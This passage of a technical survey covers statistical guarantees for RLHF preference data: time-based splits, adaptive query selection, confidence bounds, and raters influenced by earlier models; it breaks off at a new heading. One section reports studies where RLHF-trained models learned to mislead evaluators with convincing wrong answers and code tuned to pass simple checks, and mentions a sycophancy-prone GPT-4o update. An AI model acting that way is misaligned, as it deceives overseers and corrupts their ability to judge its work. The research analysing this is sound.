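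The difference between a random split and a split by date can depend on the cut-off date, so testing one date is not enough. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared the two splits for models that predict clicks on advertisements. It measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a clicked advertisement above one that nobody clicked. On the first day after training, the random split overstated AUC by about 0.014. Over four test days, the difference ranged from −0.004 to 0.016. With a second cut-off date, the first-day difference was below 0.001 in absolute value. Preference data may behave differently, but a single cut-off could mislead there too.

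Raters, prompts and the models being compared can all change between the two periods, partly because developers choose new queries based on earlier answers. Testing only raters who worked in both periods, and weighting the prompts to the same mix, helps to isolate a change in preferences. A stricter check is to have raters label some of the same prompts and answer pairs every month and see whether the labels change.

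Varying the gap between training and test data helps to distinguish drift from serial dependence. If accuracy keeps falling as the gap grows, preferences have probably drifted. If accuracy falls once the gap reaches a week and then stays level, the random split probably overstated accuracy because its test comparisons had similar neighbours in the training data. The developer can also choose a window without knowing $\Delta$ by fitting the model to the last 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 comparisons before each of several cut-off dates and keeping the length that gives the best predictions for the following month.

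## Queries chosen in light of earlier answers

A partly trained reward model can predict many labels, so paying raters to confirm them is wasteful. In adaptive query selection, developers use the labels they have to choose the next comparison. This violates two conditions of the i.i.d. premise, because the choice of queries depends on earlier labels and the queries no longer follow the target distribution. The dependence weakens most guarantees by only a logarithmic factor, as long as the data keep covering every direction. The changed mix of queries does more damage when the model is misspecified, because it changes the reward that the fit converges to.

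### Rules for choosing the next comparison

Liu and colleagues explain that, in the linear model, the label of a comparison with feature difference $\psi$ adds $p(1-p)\psi\psi^\top$ to the information about the weights, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even split and 0.018 for a reward gap of 4, at which 98% of raters would choose the same response. For the same feature difference, the even split is therefore about 14 times as informative.

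| Rule | Comparison it picks | Uses earlier labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal design | The one that adds most to a summary of the total information, such as its determinant | Only if it estimates $p(1-p)$ |
| Disagreement | The one on which several reward models, fitted to the same labels, differ most | Yes |
| Expected information gain | The one whose label should most reduce uncertainty about the reward | Yes |
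| Near-ties | The one with the smallest estimated reward gap | Yes |

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) choose comparisons by how much 100 small networks disagree about them. A language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, the networks predict the result of every pairing, and the software requests a comparison of the pair whose predicted probabilities vary most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, this rule chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral". It ranked the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." last, since the two answers mean the same thing.

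In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) replace the ensemble with an approximate Bayesian posterior for the last layer of the network. They note that the researchers who introduced ensemble disagreement found it made results worse on some tasks.

A rule that always queries the pair with the smallest estimated gap can keep returning to the same pair, even after thousands of labels have shown that raters split evenly on it. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, avoid this by scoring each pair by the half-width of its confidence interval minus the size of its estimated gap. The score is high only if the interval extends well past zero on both sides, so that the better response is still in doubt.

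Some rules select queries without using the labels. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proposes the APO method, whose practical version favours pairs with feature differences that earlier queries cover poorly. If the features are fixed, the software could list every query before the first label arrives, so the fixed-design bound of Lemma 3.1 applies unchanged. The version in the paper's theorem also weights earlier queries by the fitted value of $p(1-p)$, which depends on the labels.

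### Two equal responses and a second opinion

The smallest example of adaptive selection has two equally good responses, A and B. One rater compares them, and the developer asks a second rater to compare them only if A wins.

| Labels | Probability | A's observed win rate | Sum of deviations from ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loses | ½ | 0 | −½ |
| A wins, then loses | ¼ | ½ | 0 |
| A wins twice | ¼ | 1 | 1 |

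The expected win rate is $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot1=\tfrac38$, although A's true win probability is ½, because querying stops if A loses the first comparison, but if A wins, a second comparison follows that can lower the rate.

The effect of this bias in a large dataset depends on how the developer combines the labels. Averaging the win rates of 1,000 such pairs gives a result close to 3/8, and adding more pairs does not remove the bias. Pooling the labels gives about 750 wins for A in 1,500 comparisons, which is the correct rate of one half. A reward model that shares its weights across all pairs pools labels in this way, while a model with a separate parameter for each response keeps the bias.

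The likelihood formula is the same as without selection. The probability of a dataset is

$$\prod_t P(\text{query}_t\mid\text{past})\;P(\text{label}_t\mid\text{query}_t,\text{past}).$$

The first factor describes the selection rule. If the rule uses only recorded data and random numbers, this factor doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it doesn't affect which $\theta$ maximizes the product. A win followed by a loss contributes $p(1-p)$ whether the developer planned two comparisons or bought the second because of the result of the first.

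Selection changes how often each dataset occurs. With two planned comparisons, win rates of 0, ½ and 1 have probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Under the rule, they have probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. The same data give the same estimate under both designs, but the estimate's sampling distribution differs. A Bayesian posterior, such as the one Cercola and colleagues approximate, also needs no correction for the rule, but its 95% intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.

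### Noise centred given the past

The proof of Lemma 3.1 conditions on the whole design, which here reveals earlier labels. In the example, a design with two comparisons reveals that A won the first, so the first label's deviation is +½ with certainty.

Anthropic's conversations have the same problem without active learning, because the list of prompts reveals every label except the last in each conversation.

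The repair is to condition on less. At the moment a rater answers, the query and all earlier labels are known, but later queries are not. If every label is correctly centred, its deviation $V_t$ has mean zero given that information. Probabilists call such a series a martingale difference sequence. The sum

$$S_n=\sum_{t=1}^n\psi_tV_t$$

then has mean zero under any selection rule. In the table above, the sums of deviations average $-\tfrac14+0+\tfrac14=0$, even though the win rate is biased.

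A mean of zero is not enough for an error bound. The proof measures $S_n$ relative to the matrix $G_n=\sum_t\psi_t\psi_t^\top$, which equals $n\Sigma$ and now also depends on the labels. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári handled this in 2011 with a self-normalized inequality, which bounds a random sum relative to a matrix built from the same data. For any fixed vector $\alpha$, consider

$$E_n(\alpha)=\exp\!\Big(\alpha^\top S_n-\tfrac18\,\alpha^\top G_n\alpha\Big).$$

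Each new label multiplies this quantity by a factor whose mean, given the past and the query, is at most 1. Its expected value therefore never exceeds 1, whatever the rule. Averaging $E_n(\alpha)$ over normally distributed vectors $\alpha$ gives a single quantity that becomes large whenever $S_n$ is large relative to $G_n$. A nonnegative process of this kind, starting at 1, ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following then holds for every $n$ at once:

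$$\|S_n\|^2_{(G_n+\lambda I)^{-1}}\;\le\;\frac14\Big[d\log\!\Big(1+\frac{4L^2n}{\lambda d}\Big)+2\log\frac1\delta\Big].$$

With $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$ again, the curvature steps of Lemma 3.1, which hold for any labels, give

$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma\;\le\;\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big(\frac2\gamma\,\|S_n\|_{(G_n+\lambda I)^{-1}}+2B\sqrt\lambda\Big).$$

When queries depend on earlier answers, the bound on the error over the compared pairs falls as $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$. For 4,096 features, a million comparisons, $L=\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the squared noise term is about 6.5 times as large as for a fixed design, so guaranteeing the same error takes roughly 6.5 times as many comparisons. The bound is larger because it holds for every possible rule for choosing queries. A particular rule may need far fewer extra comparisons, or even fewer comparisons than a fixed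 design.

Faury and co-authors refined the inequality for logistic models in 2020. Their version weights each query by the variance of its label, $p(1-p)$, instead of applying the worst-case curvature $\gamma$ to every comparison. Das and colleagues proved a related bound for preference data. For fixed limits on the rewards, it is of order $\sqrt{d\log t+\log(t/\delta)}$ after $t$ labels.

### Consistency, intervals and the cost of dimension

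A small error over the compared pairs does not ensure that every weight converges, because an adaptive rule may stop choosing pairs that give information about some of the weights. For example, if a rule drops a response after its first loss, a good response that loses once by chance keeps its low score, however many other comparisons the developer collects.

Lai and Wei showed in 1982 that the estimated weights in linear regression converge to the true weights if the smallest eigenvalue of $G_n$ grows faster than the logarithm of the largest. With bounded features, it is enough for the smallest eigenvalue to grow faster than $\log n$. If the queries are fixed in advance, it only has to grow without limit. The bound above gives the same $\log n$ condition for the logistic model, since the squared error in the weights is at most of order $\log n$ divided by the smallest eigenvalue.

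Even a consistent estimate can have misleading error bars. Suppose a developer compares two equally good responses in up to ten equal batches, checks the ordinary 95% interval for the win rate after each batch, and switches to another pair once the interval excludes 50%. About 19% of such pairs will end with a false winner, rather than the 5% the interval implies. With unlimited batches, every such pair will eventually produce a false winner. Rules that stop asking about a pair once it has a clear winner work this way. The self-normalized bound avoids the problem because it holds at all sample sizes simultaneously.

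Ordinary confidence intervals remain valid in large samples if adaptive sampling stabilizes. Lai and Wei showed that the usual normal approximation holds when $G_n$, scaled by a nonrandom matrix, converges to the identity and no single query dominates. These conditions hold when each pair's share of the queries approaches a fixed positive value. They can fail if chance variation in early answers permanently affects how much data each pair receives.

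Adaptive selection also widens the error bound when the developer wants one particular prediction. Let $\psi_0$ be the feature difference for a pair chosen before collection starts. With a fixed design, the error in the pair's predicted gap is of order $\|\psi_0\|_{G_n^{-1}}\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$, with no separate factor for the number of features. With adaptive selection, the self-normalized bound replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ with about $d\log n$. For 4,096 features, that widens the interval at least 64-fold.

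The small example shows where a factor of $\sqrt d$ can come from. Suppose the developer repeats the procedure on 100 separate pairs and adds up A's win rates. The correct total is 50, but the procedure gives 37.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.1. Each pair adds the same bias, so the total bias grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number. With 10,000 pairs, the bias is 30 standard deviations. Lattimore proved in 2023, for a continuous-time version of linear regression, that the bound cannot be improved in general.

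Zhao and Jun avoid the wider intervals by collecting labels twice. Their experimental-design algorithm chooses queries over several rounds, then sends the full list to raters again and fits the final model only to the new labels. Given the list, the new labels are independent, so the narrower fixed-design intervals apply. Relabeling doubles the cost of the main rounds and requires new raters, since someone who remembers a pair may repeat their earlier answer.

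### When the chosen queries differ from the target

The repairs so far address only the noise, so the chosen queries may still differ from the prompts and responses on which the developer wants the reward model to be right. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the features capture the reward, this mismatch affects only the precision of the estimate. Otherwise, the fit converges to a pseudo-true reward that depends on how the queries were chosen.

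In the earlier example with two groups of raters and responses A, B and C, the fitted gap between A and B converges to 0.23 when raters compare all three pairs equally often. The pooled labels are closest to even for A and C, so a rule that selects near-ties would choose that pair most often. If 80% of comparisons were between A and C and 10% were on each other pair, the fitted gap between A and B would converge to 0.14, even though the raters' preferences had not changed.

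Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, point out that this can alter rankings even with arbitrarily large samples. The standard correction is importance weighting. Each record counts in proportion to

$$w_t=\frac{\text{probability of the query under the target distribution}}{\text{probability with which the rule chose it}}.$$

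Given the earlier queries and answers, the weighted gradient then has the same mean as under the target distribution. In the example, A–C comparisons get a weight of 0.42 and the others get 3.33, which brings the limit back to 0.23.

The weights increase the variance. If $q_a$ is the target share of pair $a$ and $\pi_a$ its sampled share, the effective sample size is about $n/\sum_a(q_a^2/\pi_a)$. When three pairs have equal target shares but are sampled at 80%, 10% and 10%, 10,000 weighted comparisons have an effective sample size of about 4,200. At 98%, 1% and 1%, it falls to about 450. If the rule never chooses a pair, no weight can correct for its absence.

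A rule that always takes the top-scoring query gives every other query a probability of zero, so weighting requires the selection to be partly random. If a random fifth of the queries comes from the target distribution, no weight exceeds 5 and the effective sample size is at least $n/5$. The developer must also record the selection probabilities when the queries are chosen, because reconstructing them later would require rerunning every past version of the reward model.

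Sargent and colleagues reduce the variance with a language model that predicts human votes. Their method, PP-Rank, averages these predictions over many unlabelled prompts and uses weighted human votes to correct the predictor's errors, so a biased predictor doesn't bias the result. In synthetic experiments, the method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53%. They also prove that when the predictor is imperfect, some random sampling must continue for estimates to keep the usual $1/\sqrt n$ precision.

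Weighting protects against misspecification, but it is not always worthwhile, because the unweighted fit is consistent and usually more precise when the model is correct.

A test set needs random sampling in either case. Randomly splitting a collection of near-ties puts near-ties in both the training and test sets, and a good reward model might predict only 55% of them correctly, compared with 75% of typical comparisons. The developer should set aside prompts and responses from the target distribution and buy labels for all of them, whatever the model predicts. Those labels must not influence later queries.

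### What active selection saves

Theorem 4.3 of Das and colleagues shows how choosing uncertain queries can help. At each step, APO queries the pair with the widest uncertainty, which bounds the uncertainty of every other pair. Each answer narrows the uncertainty in the queried direction, which limits how often wide uncertainty can recur. The largest loss on any prompt in the pool therefore falls as $1/\sqrt T$ in the number of labels $T$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound also contains the square root of the worst-case value of $1/(p(1-p))$, which can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards.

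The same paper proves that uniform sampling can leave a constant loss, but the construction is narrow. It has $N$ prompts, far more than the $T$ labels, and only one prompt provides information about a certain direction. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, uniform sampling leads the model to choose the wrong response on that prompt with probability at least 98%, at a loss of 9.2. Averaged over all prompts, the loss is only 0.0009. Uniform sampling therefore fails here when judged by the worst prompt. That standard may be right for rare dangerous requests, but it is demanding for ordinary use.

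The theoretical algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) avoids requesting labels for pairs that earlier data cover well. Let $g$ be the smallest nonzero gap between the best response and any other, over all prompts. Up to logarithmic factors, the total regret is of order $d^2/g$ and the number of labels is of order $d^2/g^2$, however many prompts arrive. The developer must know $g$ or search for a suitable value. For $d=4{,}096$ features and $g=0.1$, the formula gives about 1.7 billion labels before constants, so the result is useful for showing that the number of labels stays finite.

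The number of labels saved by Zhao and Jun's greedy near-tie rule depends on the set of pairs. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, one with a small gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest with a gap of 1, and the goal is to identify the better response in every pair. A rule that equalizes uncertainty needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these formulas give 10,000 and 200. There is no saving if all pairs are equally close. The saving also depends on the goal, since choosing the worse response in the close pair loses only 0.1 of reward, and half of the 200 labels go to avoiding that mistake.

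Experiments report savings of very different sizes.

| Experiment | Result | Source of new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, film reviews with GPT-2 | 5% of the pool, chosen by APO, gave higher accuracy than a random 40% | Sentiment classifier |
| Ji and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model | 32,000 labels gave a benchmark average of 59.0; all 62,000 gave 58.7 | Existing preference dataset |
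| Asghari and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter model | Fewer than 20,000 labels matched 200,000 collected without updating the model | Simulated raters |

None of these tests had raters answer new queries as the rule chose them. APO's eightfold saving came from the version that ignores labels, so it is evidence for good coverage of the features rather than for adaptivity. In a test on Anthropic's dialogue data, Das and colleagues deliberately filled the training pool with close pairs, and the policy trained with APO won 60% of matches against the one trained with random selection.

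The saving that Ji and colleagues report comes mainly from letting the model label some pairs itself, rather than from selecting which pairs to query. Their active-query version of DPO, ADPO, requests labels for near-ties and uses the model's own labels for the remaining pairs. (The printed rule has the inequality reversed, as shown by the number of requested labels, which rises with the threshold.) Without the model's own labels, the average score was at most 58.5 with 38,000 to 43,000 requested labels, slightly below the 58.6 that ordinary DPO reached with 35,700.

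Self-made labels also violate correct centring, because the model labels a response as preferred every time even if only 80% of raters would prefer it. ADPO's higher average depends on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where it scored 3.6 points above DPO. On the other five benchmarks, it scored 0.3 points below DPO on average. Ji and colleagues state that their theory does not cover ADPO.

Asghari and colleagues' best method chooses uncertain pairs and also updates the language model after every 64 labels, so new queries contain responses from a changed model. They found that both changes helped. Their simulated raters follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with independent labels and one fixed reward, so correct centring holds by construction. The projected thousandfold saving at a million labels comes from extending a fitted curve well beyond the data.

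Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward model on Anthropic's data in batches of 50 labels and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their greedy rule had the best accuracy. Optimal design did well early and then improved little, while choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gap started slowly and caught up. In a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard pairs that shared one direction, the smallest-gap rule used its labels on the hard pairs, which left the intervals for many easy pairs wide.

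Random selection can be hard to improve on when the language model already produces varied responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection in DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Active selection gave no consistent gain and took about 20 times as long per cycle, but it prevented some training runs of the weakest model from collapsing. The only active rule tested picked pairs with large estimated gaps, which are the least informative under the Bradley-Terry formula, so the result is weak evidence about rules that pick near-ties or disagreements.

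### Chatbot Arena's sampling rule and error bars

Chatbot Arena, which fits one Bradley-Terry score per model to visitors' votes, has used an adaptive rule to choose which models meet. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) gives a version of the rule for one target model. If $N$ is the number of votes on a pair and $v$ the estimated variance for that pair, the priority of the pair is

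$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}-\sqrt{\frac{v}{N+1}},$$

the amount by which one more vote would shrink the standard error. With equal variances, a pair with 100 votes has about eight times the priority of a pair with 400. The rule therefore mostly evens out the vote counts. Earlier votes affect it only through the estimated variance, which makes it much less adaptive than a rule that pursues near-ties.

The platform's paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), tested the confidence intervals in simulation. The researchers drew scores at random, simulated votes and found that the intervals contained the true scores about as often as intended, regardless of the number of models. To test the sampling rule, they fitted scores to 213,576 real votes and simulated new votes from the fit. Both tests use votes that follow the Bradley-Terry model, so neither can show how well the intervals or the sampling rule work when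 real votes don't follow it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) states that the Bradley-Terry model assumes an unbiased sampling process. This is stricter than necessary if the model is correct, because the scores then remain consistent even when recorded votes determine which comparisons to make next. Uneven sampling does shift the scores when the model is misspecified. The misfit Xing measured in Arena votes was small, so the shift is probably small for most language models, though it could reorder those with close scores.

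Too few votes can be a bigger problem. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, in which the first-placed model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29. The top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

PP-Rank provides large-sample intervals for leaderboards of this kind. It assumes a fixed list of models, known selection probabilities and prompts drawn independently from one distribution. A reward model, by contrast, has thousands of weights, learns from many labels by the same raters, and must score responses that nobody has compared. Liu and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that valid inference "remains largely open" when data are collected adaptively, prompts are uneven and raters differ.

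## Raters whose judgments earlier models have changed

Adaptive selection changes which questions raters answer, and a model trained on their answers can also change how they answer later. In each collection round, a developer gathers comparisons, fits a reward model and uses it to train a new language model. If experience with that language model changes how raters label later comparisons, an error in one reward model can carry over to the next, and more comparisons from the same raters won't remove it.

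### How one round reaches the next

Bai and colleagues collected Anthropic's helpfulness data in three stages. Crowdworkers first made 44,000 comparisons of responses from a model that had not yet learned from their feedback. A reward model fitted to early comparisons then picked the best of several candidate responses, usually 16, and crowdworkers made another 52,000 comparisons of these. In the last stage, they made 22,000 comparisons of responses from models trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers updated roughly weekly for about five weeks.

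Meta worked in a similar way on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than a million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of responses from the latest version of the model, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those it has seen. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also made the prompts more complex as the model improved and gave annotators feedback on their work.

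More recent accounts involve ordinary users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's social chat models, the later ones trained partly on conversations from Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the update's changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the coding company Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version of its model every five hours.

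A model can affect its successor's data by at least five routes.

| Route | Effect on the next round | Do bounds for adaptive queries cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses shown | Raters compare responses from the new model | Yes |
| Standards | Raters who are used to the model judge the same pair differently | No |
| Misleading outputs | Raters favour convincing errors | Only if the goal is to predict what raters approve |
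| Labelling with a model's help | Some labels repeat a model's judgment | No |
| Who stays | A different mix of people gives the labels | No |

### Why bounds for adaptive queries do not cover changed raters

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) analyses data collection in repeated batches. In batch $t$, the developer draws prompts $x$ from a fixed distribution and samples two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, from a pair of policies, $\hat\pi_t^1$ and $\hat\pi_t^2$, which depend on all the earlier data. The label favours the first response with probability $P^*(x,y_1,y_2)$. The responses can change in every batch, but $P^*$ has no subscript $t$, so the theory assumes that people's preferences between any two given responses stay the same.

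The martingale bounds for adaptive queries have the same restriction, because they require correct centring. If an earlier model has changed the rater, the label's deviation $V_i$ has some nonzero mean $\mu_i$ given the past, and the sum in the proof splits in two:

$$\sum_i\psi_iV_i=\sum_i\psi_i(V_i-\mu_i)+\sum_i\psi_i\mu_i .$$

The bound still applies to the first sum, so this part of the error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. If the raters' judgments have shifted in a consistent direction, the second sum grows in proportion to the number of comparisons and causes a lasting bias, like the nonzero means in the discussion of Lemma 3.1.

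### How errors accumulate over rounds

Let $g$ be the reward gap between two kinds of response before any model has influenced the raters, and let $\hat g_t$ be the estimate after round $t$. Suppose that the raters' own gap moves part of the way towards the previous estimate, with weight $a$. Suppose also that something else, such as fluent errors that raters miss, pushes the gap by $b$ in every round. Then

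$$\hat g_t=(1-a)\,g+a\,\hat g_{t-1}+b+\varepsilon_t ,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$. Subtracting $g$ shows that the error $e_t=\hat g_t-g$ follows $e_t=a\,e_{t-1}+b+\varepsilon_t$.

With $a=0.8$, four fifths of each error carries over to the next round. The variance settles where $v=a^2v+s^2$, which gives $v=s^2/(1-a^2)\approx2.8\,s^2$, or 2.8 times the variance from a single round. The pushes add up to $b(1+0.8+0.64+\cdots)=5b$. With $a=1$, errors never fade, and after $t$ rounds the error has mean $tb$ and variance $ts^2$, so it grows without limit.

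Collecting more comparisons per round reduces $s^2$ but leaves the bias of $5b$ unchanged. Adding rounds of the same size reduces neither.

These formulas assume that the developer fits each model only to the latest round. Meta did something close to this for the DPO stage of Llama 3, but it fitted the reward models to all the preference data collected so far. If rounds are equally large and reward gaps are small, fitting to all rounds is roughly the same as averaging them, and the error follows

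$$e_t=\Big(1-\frac{1-a}{t}\Big)e_{t-1}+\frac{b+\varepsilon_t}{t}.$$

The table gives the bias in multiples of $b$ and the standard error in multiples of $s$, starting from raters whom no model has influenced.

| Weight $a$ | Data in each fit | Bias after 10 rounds | Bias in the long run | Standard error after 10 rounds | Standard error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Latest round | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
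| 0 | All rounds | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Latest round | 4.5 | 5 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | All rounds | 2.3 | 5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | Latest round | 10 | No limit | 3.16 | No limit |
| 1 | All rounds | 2.9 | No limit | 1.24 | 1.28 |

When $a=0.8$, pooling slows the growth of the bias but doesn't lower its final level. The noise eventually disappears, but only as $t^{-0.2}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with four times without feedback. With $a=1$ and no push, the pooled estimate converges to a value that depends on chance in the early rounds, much as the choice of panel determined the limit in the example of two panels and a coin.

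Raters may also react against a model. If they mark down long answers because the last model was too wordy, $a$ is negative and the feedback dampens errors. When $a=-0.5$ and each fit uses the latest round, the push settles at $0.67b$. None of the studies discussed below measures $a$, so 0.8 is only an illustration.

### Why held-out accuracy can stay good

Suppose that raters initially prefer direct answers to flattering ones by a reward gap of 0.5, that $a=0.8$, and that each round pushes them 0.2 towards flattery. If the developer uses only the latest round, the gap eventually becomes 0.5 in favour of flattery.

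The reward model predicts 62% of held-out labels correctly before earlier models begin to change the raters' judgments. Its long-run accuracy is also 62%, because the test labels come from the same changed raters. On labels from the original raters, it would be right only 38% of the time. Accuracy on held-out labels does fall to about 50% in the third round, when the changing raters are almost evenly split, but a developer could easily conclude that the responses had become harder to tell apart.

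For *Llama 2*, Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch as a test set. These test sets cannot show whether raters' judgments have changed since the first batch.

### Standards that raters form from earlier models

The documented rounds show signs of change, but the responses and the raters changed at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on comparisons from each stage. It predicted the raters' choice in 74% of comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. They concluded that better responses are harder to distinguish, but less consistent raters could also have produced this decline.

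In *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that raters called nearly equal rose over time, which alone lowers reward-model accuracy. On helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness reward model was right 81% of the time when raters called one response "significantly better", but only 55% of the time when they called it "negligibly better" or were unsure. Moving a tenth of the test pairs from the top category to the bottom one would lower accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, even if no rater had changed.

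Bai and colleagues reported that ratings of their early models were closer together than in a similar earlier experiment. They thought the main reason was a change in how the models sampled text, but they also suggested that crowdworkers' expectations might have changed, because the workers had mostly been using better models before the test. They had not kept the pool of raters fixed, so they could not check this.

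Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons from 2024. The table shows the percentage of labels each model predicted correctly when annotators judged responses to existing conversations.

| Training data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
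| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model lost about 15 points within a month. When annotators instead chatted with the characters themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy measured within one round can therefore be badly out of date by the next.

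The bottom row is evidence against a general reversal of preferences, because a single model fits all four batches well. Nie and colleagues attribute the good fit to their consistent annotation guidelines. But the raters could still have changed modestly, because a large network might use a response's style to identify its batch and score each batch by a different standard.

Developers also change raters' standards deliberately. After the twelfth generation of Meta's chat models used too many emojis and did worse with users, Nie and colleagues adjusted the annotation guidelines and the mix of data. Later labels depended on an earlier model through those guidelines, even if no annotator's own taste had changed.

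*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows how much instructions can affect people who give preference labels. Participants compared short paths of a vehicle on a grid. The researchers taught everyone the same scoring rules, such as a point for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal, then tried to change how participants turned these scores into preferences. One method was to judge each path by the points it collected, and another was to judge it by how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones.

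| Intervention | Participants in each group | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant total for each path | 39–43 | Significant for both methods |
| Training people to use one method | 10 | Significant for both methods |
| The same training, followed by a new game | 10 | Significant only for points collected |
| Changing the question | 9 | Significant only for points collected |

Labels can therefore change while the reward the experimenters taught stays the same. Closer agreement with the assumed method did not always help, since training people to count points led to worse learned rewards in the original game. Most groups were small, and the influence came from instructions and interfaces, not from months of work with a language model.

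Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments by Treiman and co-authors (2024, 2025) in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system. Some overrode their own judgments to teach the system a norm. Raters who try to correct the previous model in this way would produce the negative feedback described above.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. A language-model writing assistant that favoured one side shifted both their texts and their answers to a later survey towards that side. The participants were not rating model responses, so the study makes a similar effect on raters plausible but does not show how large it would be.

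### Outputs that mislead raters

A model can also distort labels without changing raters' standards, by making errors that are harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

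The evaluators judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. One reward model for the reading task was general, fitted to comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Training with it raised the share of answers that people approved by 9.4 percentage points but hardly changed how many were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model specific to the task, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

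For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. After this training, people's rate of accepting wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. Evaluators reported that the trained model's programs were less readable and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

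This is strong evidence of misleading outputs, because the study had known correct answers and paid evaluators more for being right. It does not show that errors accumulate. The evaluators judged correctness instead of comparing responses, and their judgments were not used to train another model.

The meaning of a guarantee for such labels depends on the developer's target. If the target is what a person will approve after three minutes of reading, the labels can be correctly centred, and the bounds for adaptive queries apply. If the target is correctness, the fit converges to the wrong reward, and the fluent errors act as the push $b$.

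### Labels made with a model's help

Raters may ask a language model which response is better. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33–46% of crowdworkers used a language model when asked to summarize research abstracts. Choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, so the share of raters who use one for preference labels could be quite different.

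The effect depends on how raters use the earlier model's help. Suppose a share $a$ of labels are copied from the previous reward model and the rest come from people whose judgments have not changed. If the copied labels are random draws from that model's predicted probabilities, errors fade from round to round as long as $a$ is below 1.

If the copied labels always name the response that the earlier reward model scored higher, one early mistake can become permanent. Suppose 55% of people prefer response A, but the first reward model ranks B higher. If 30% of the labels in the next round copy that ranking, only $0.7\times55\%=38.5\%$ of all labels favour A. The new reward model also ranks B higher, however many labels the developer collects, and the same happens in every later round.

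If an earlier model wrongly ranks B above A and 55% of people prefer A, the mistake can persist when raters copy the model's ranking in just over 9% of labels. If 73% of people prefer A, it takes about 32%. Close pairs are therefore the most vulnerable, and many active-learning rules select them.

### Changes in who stays

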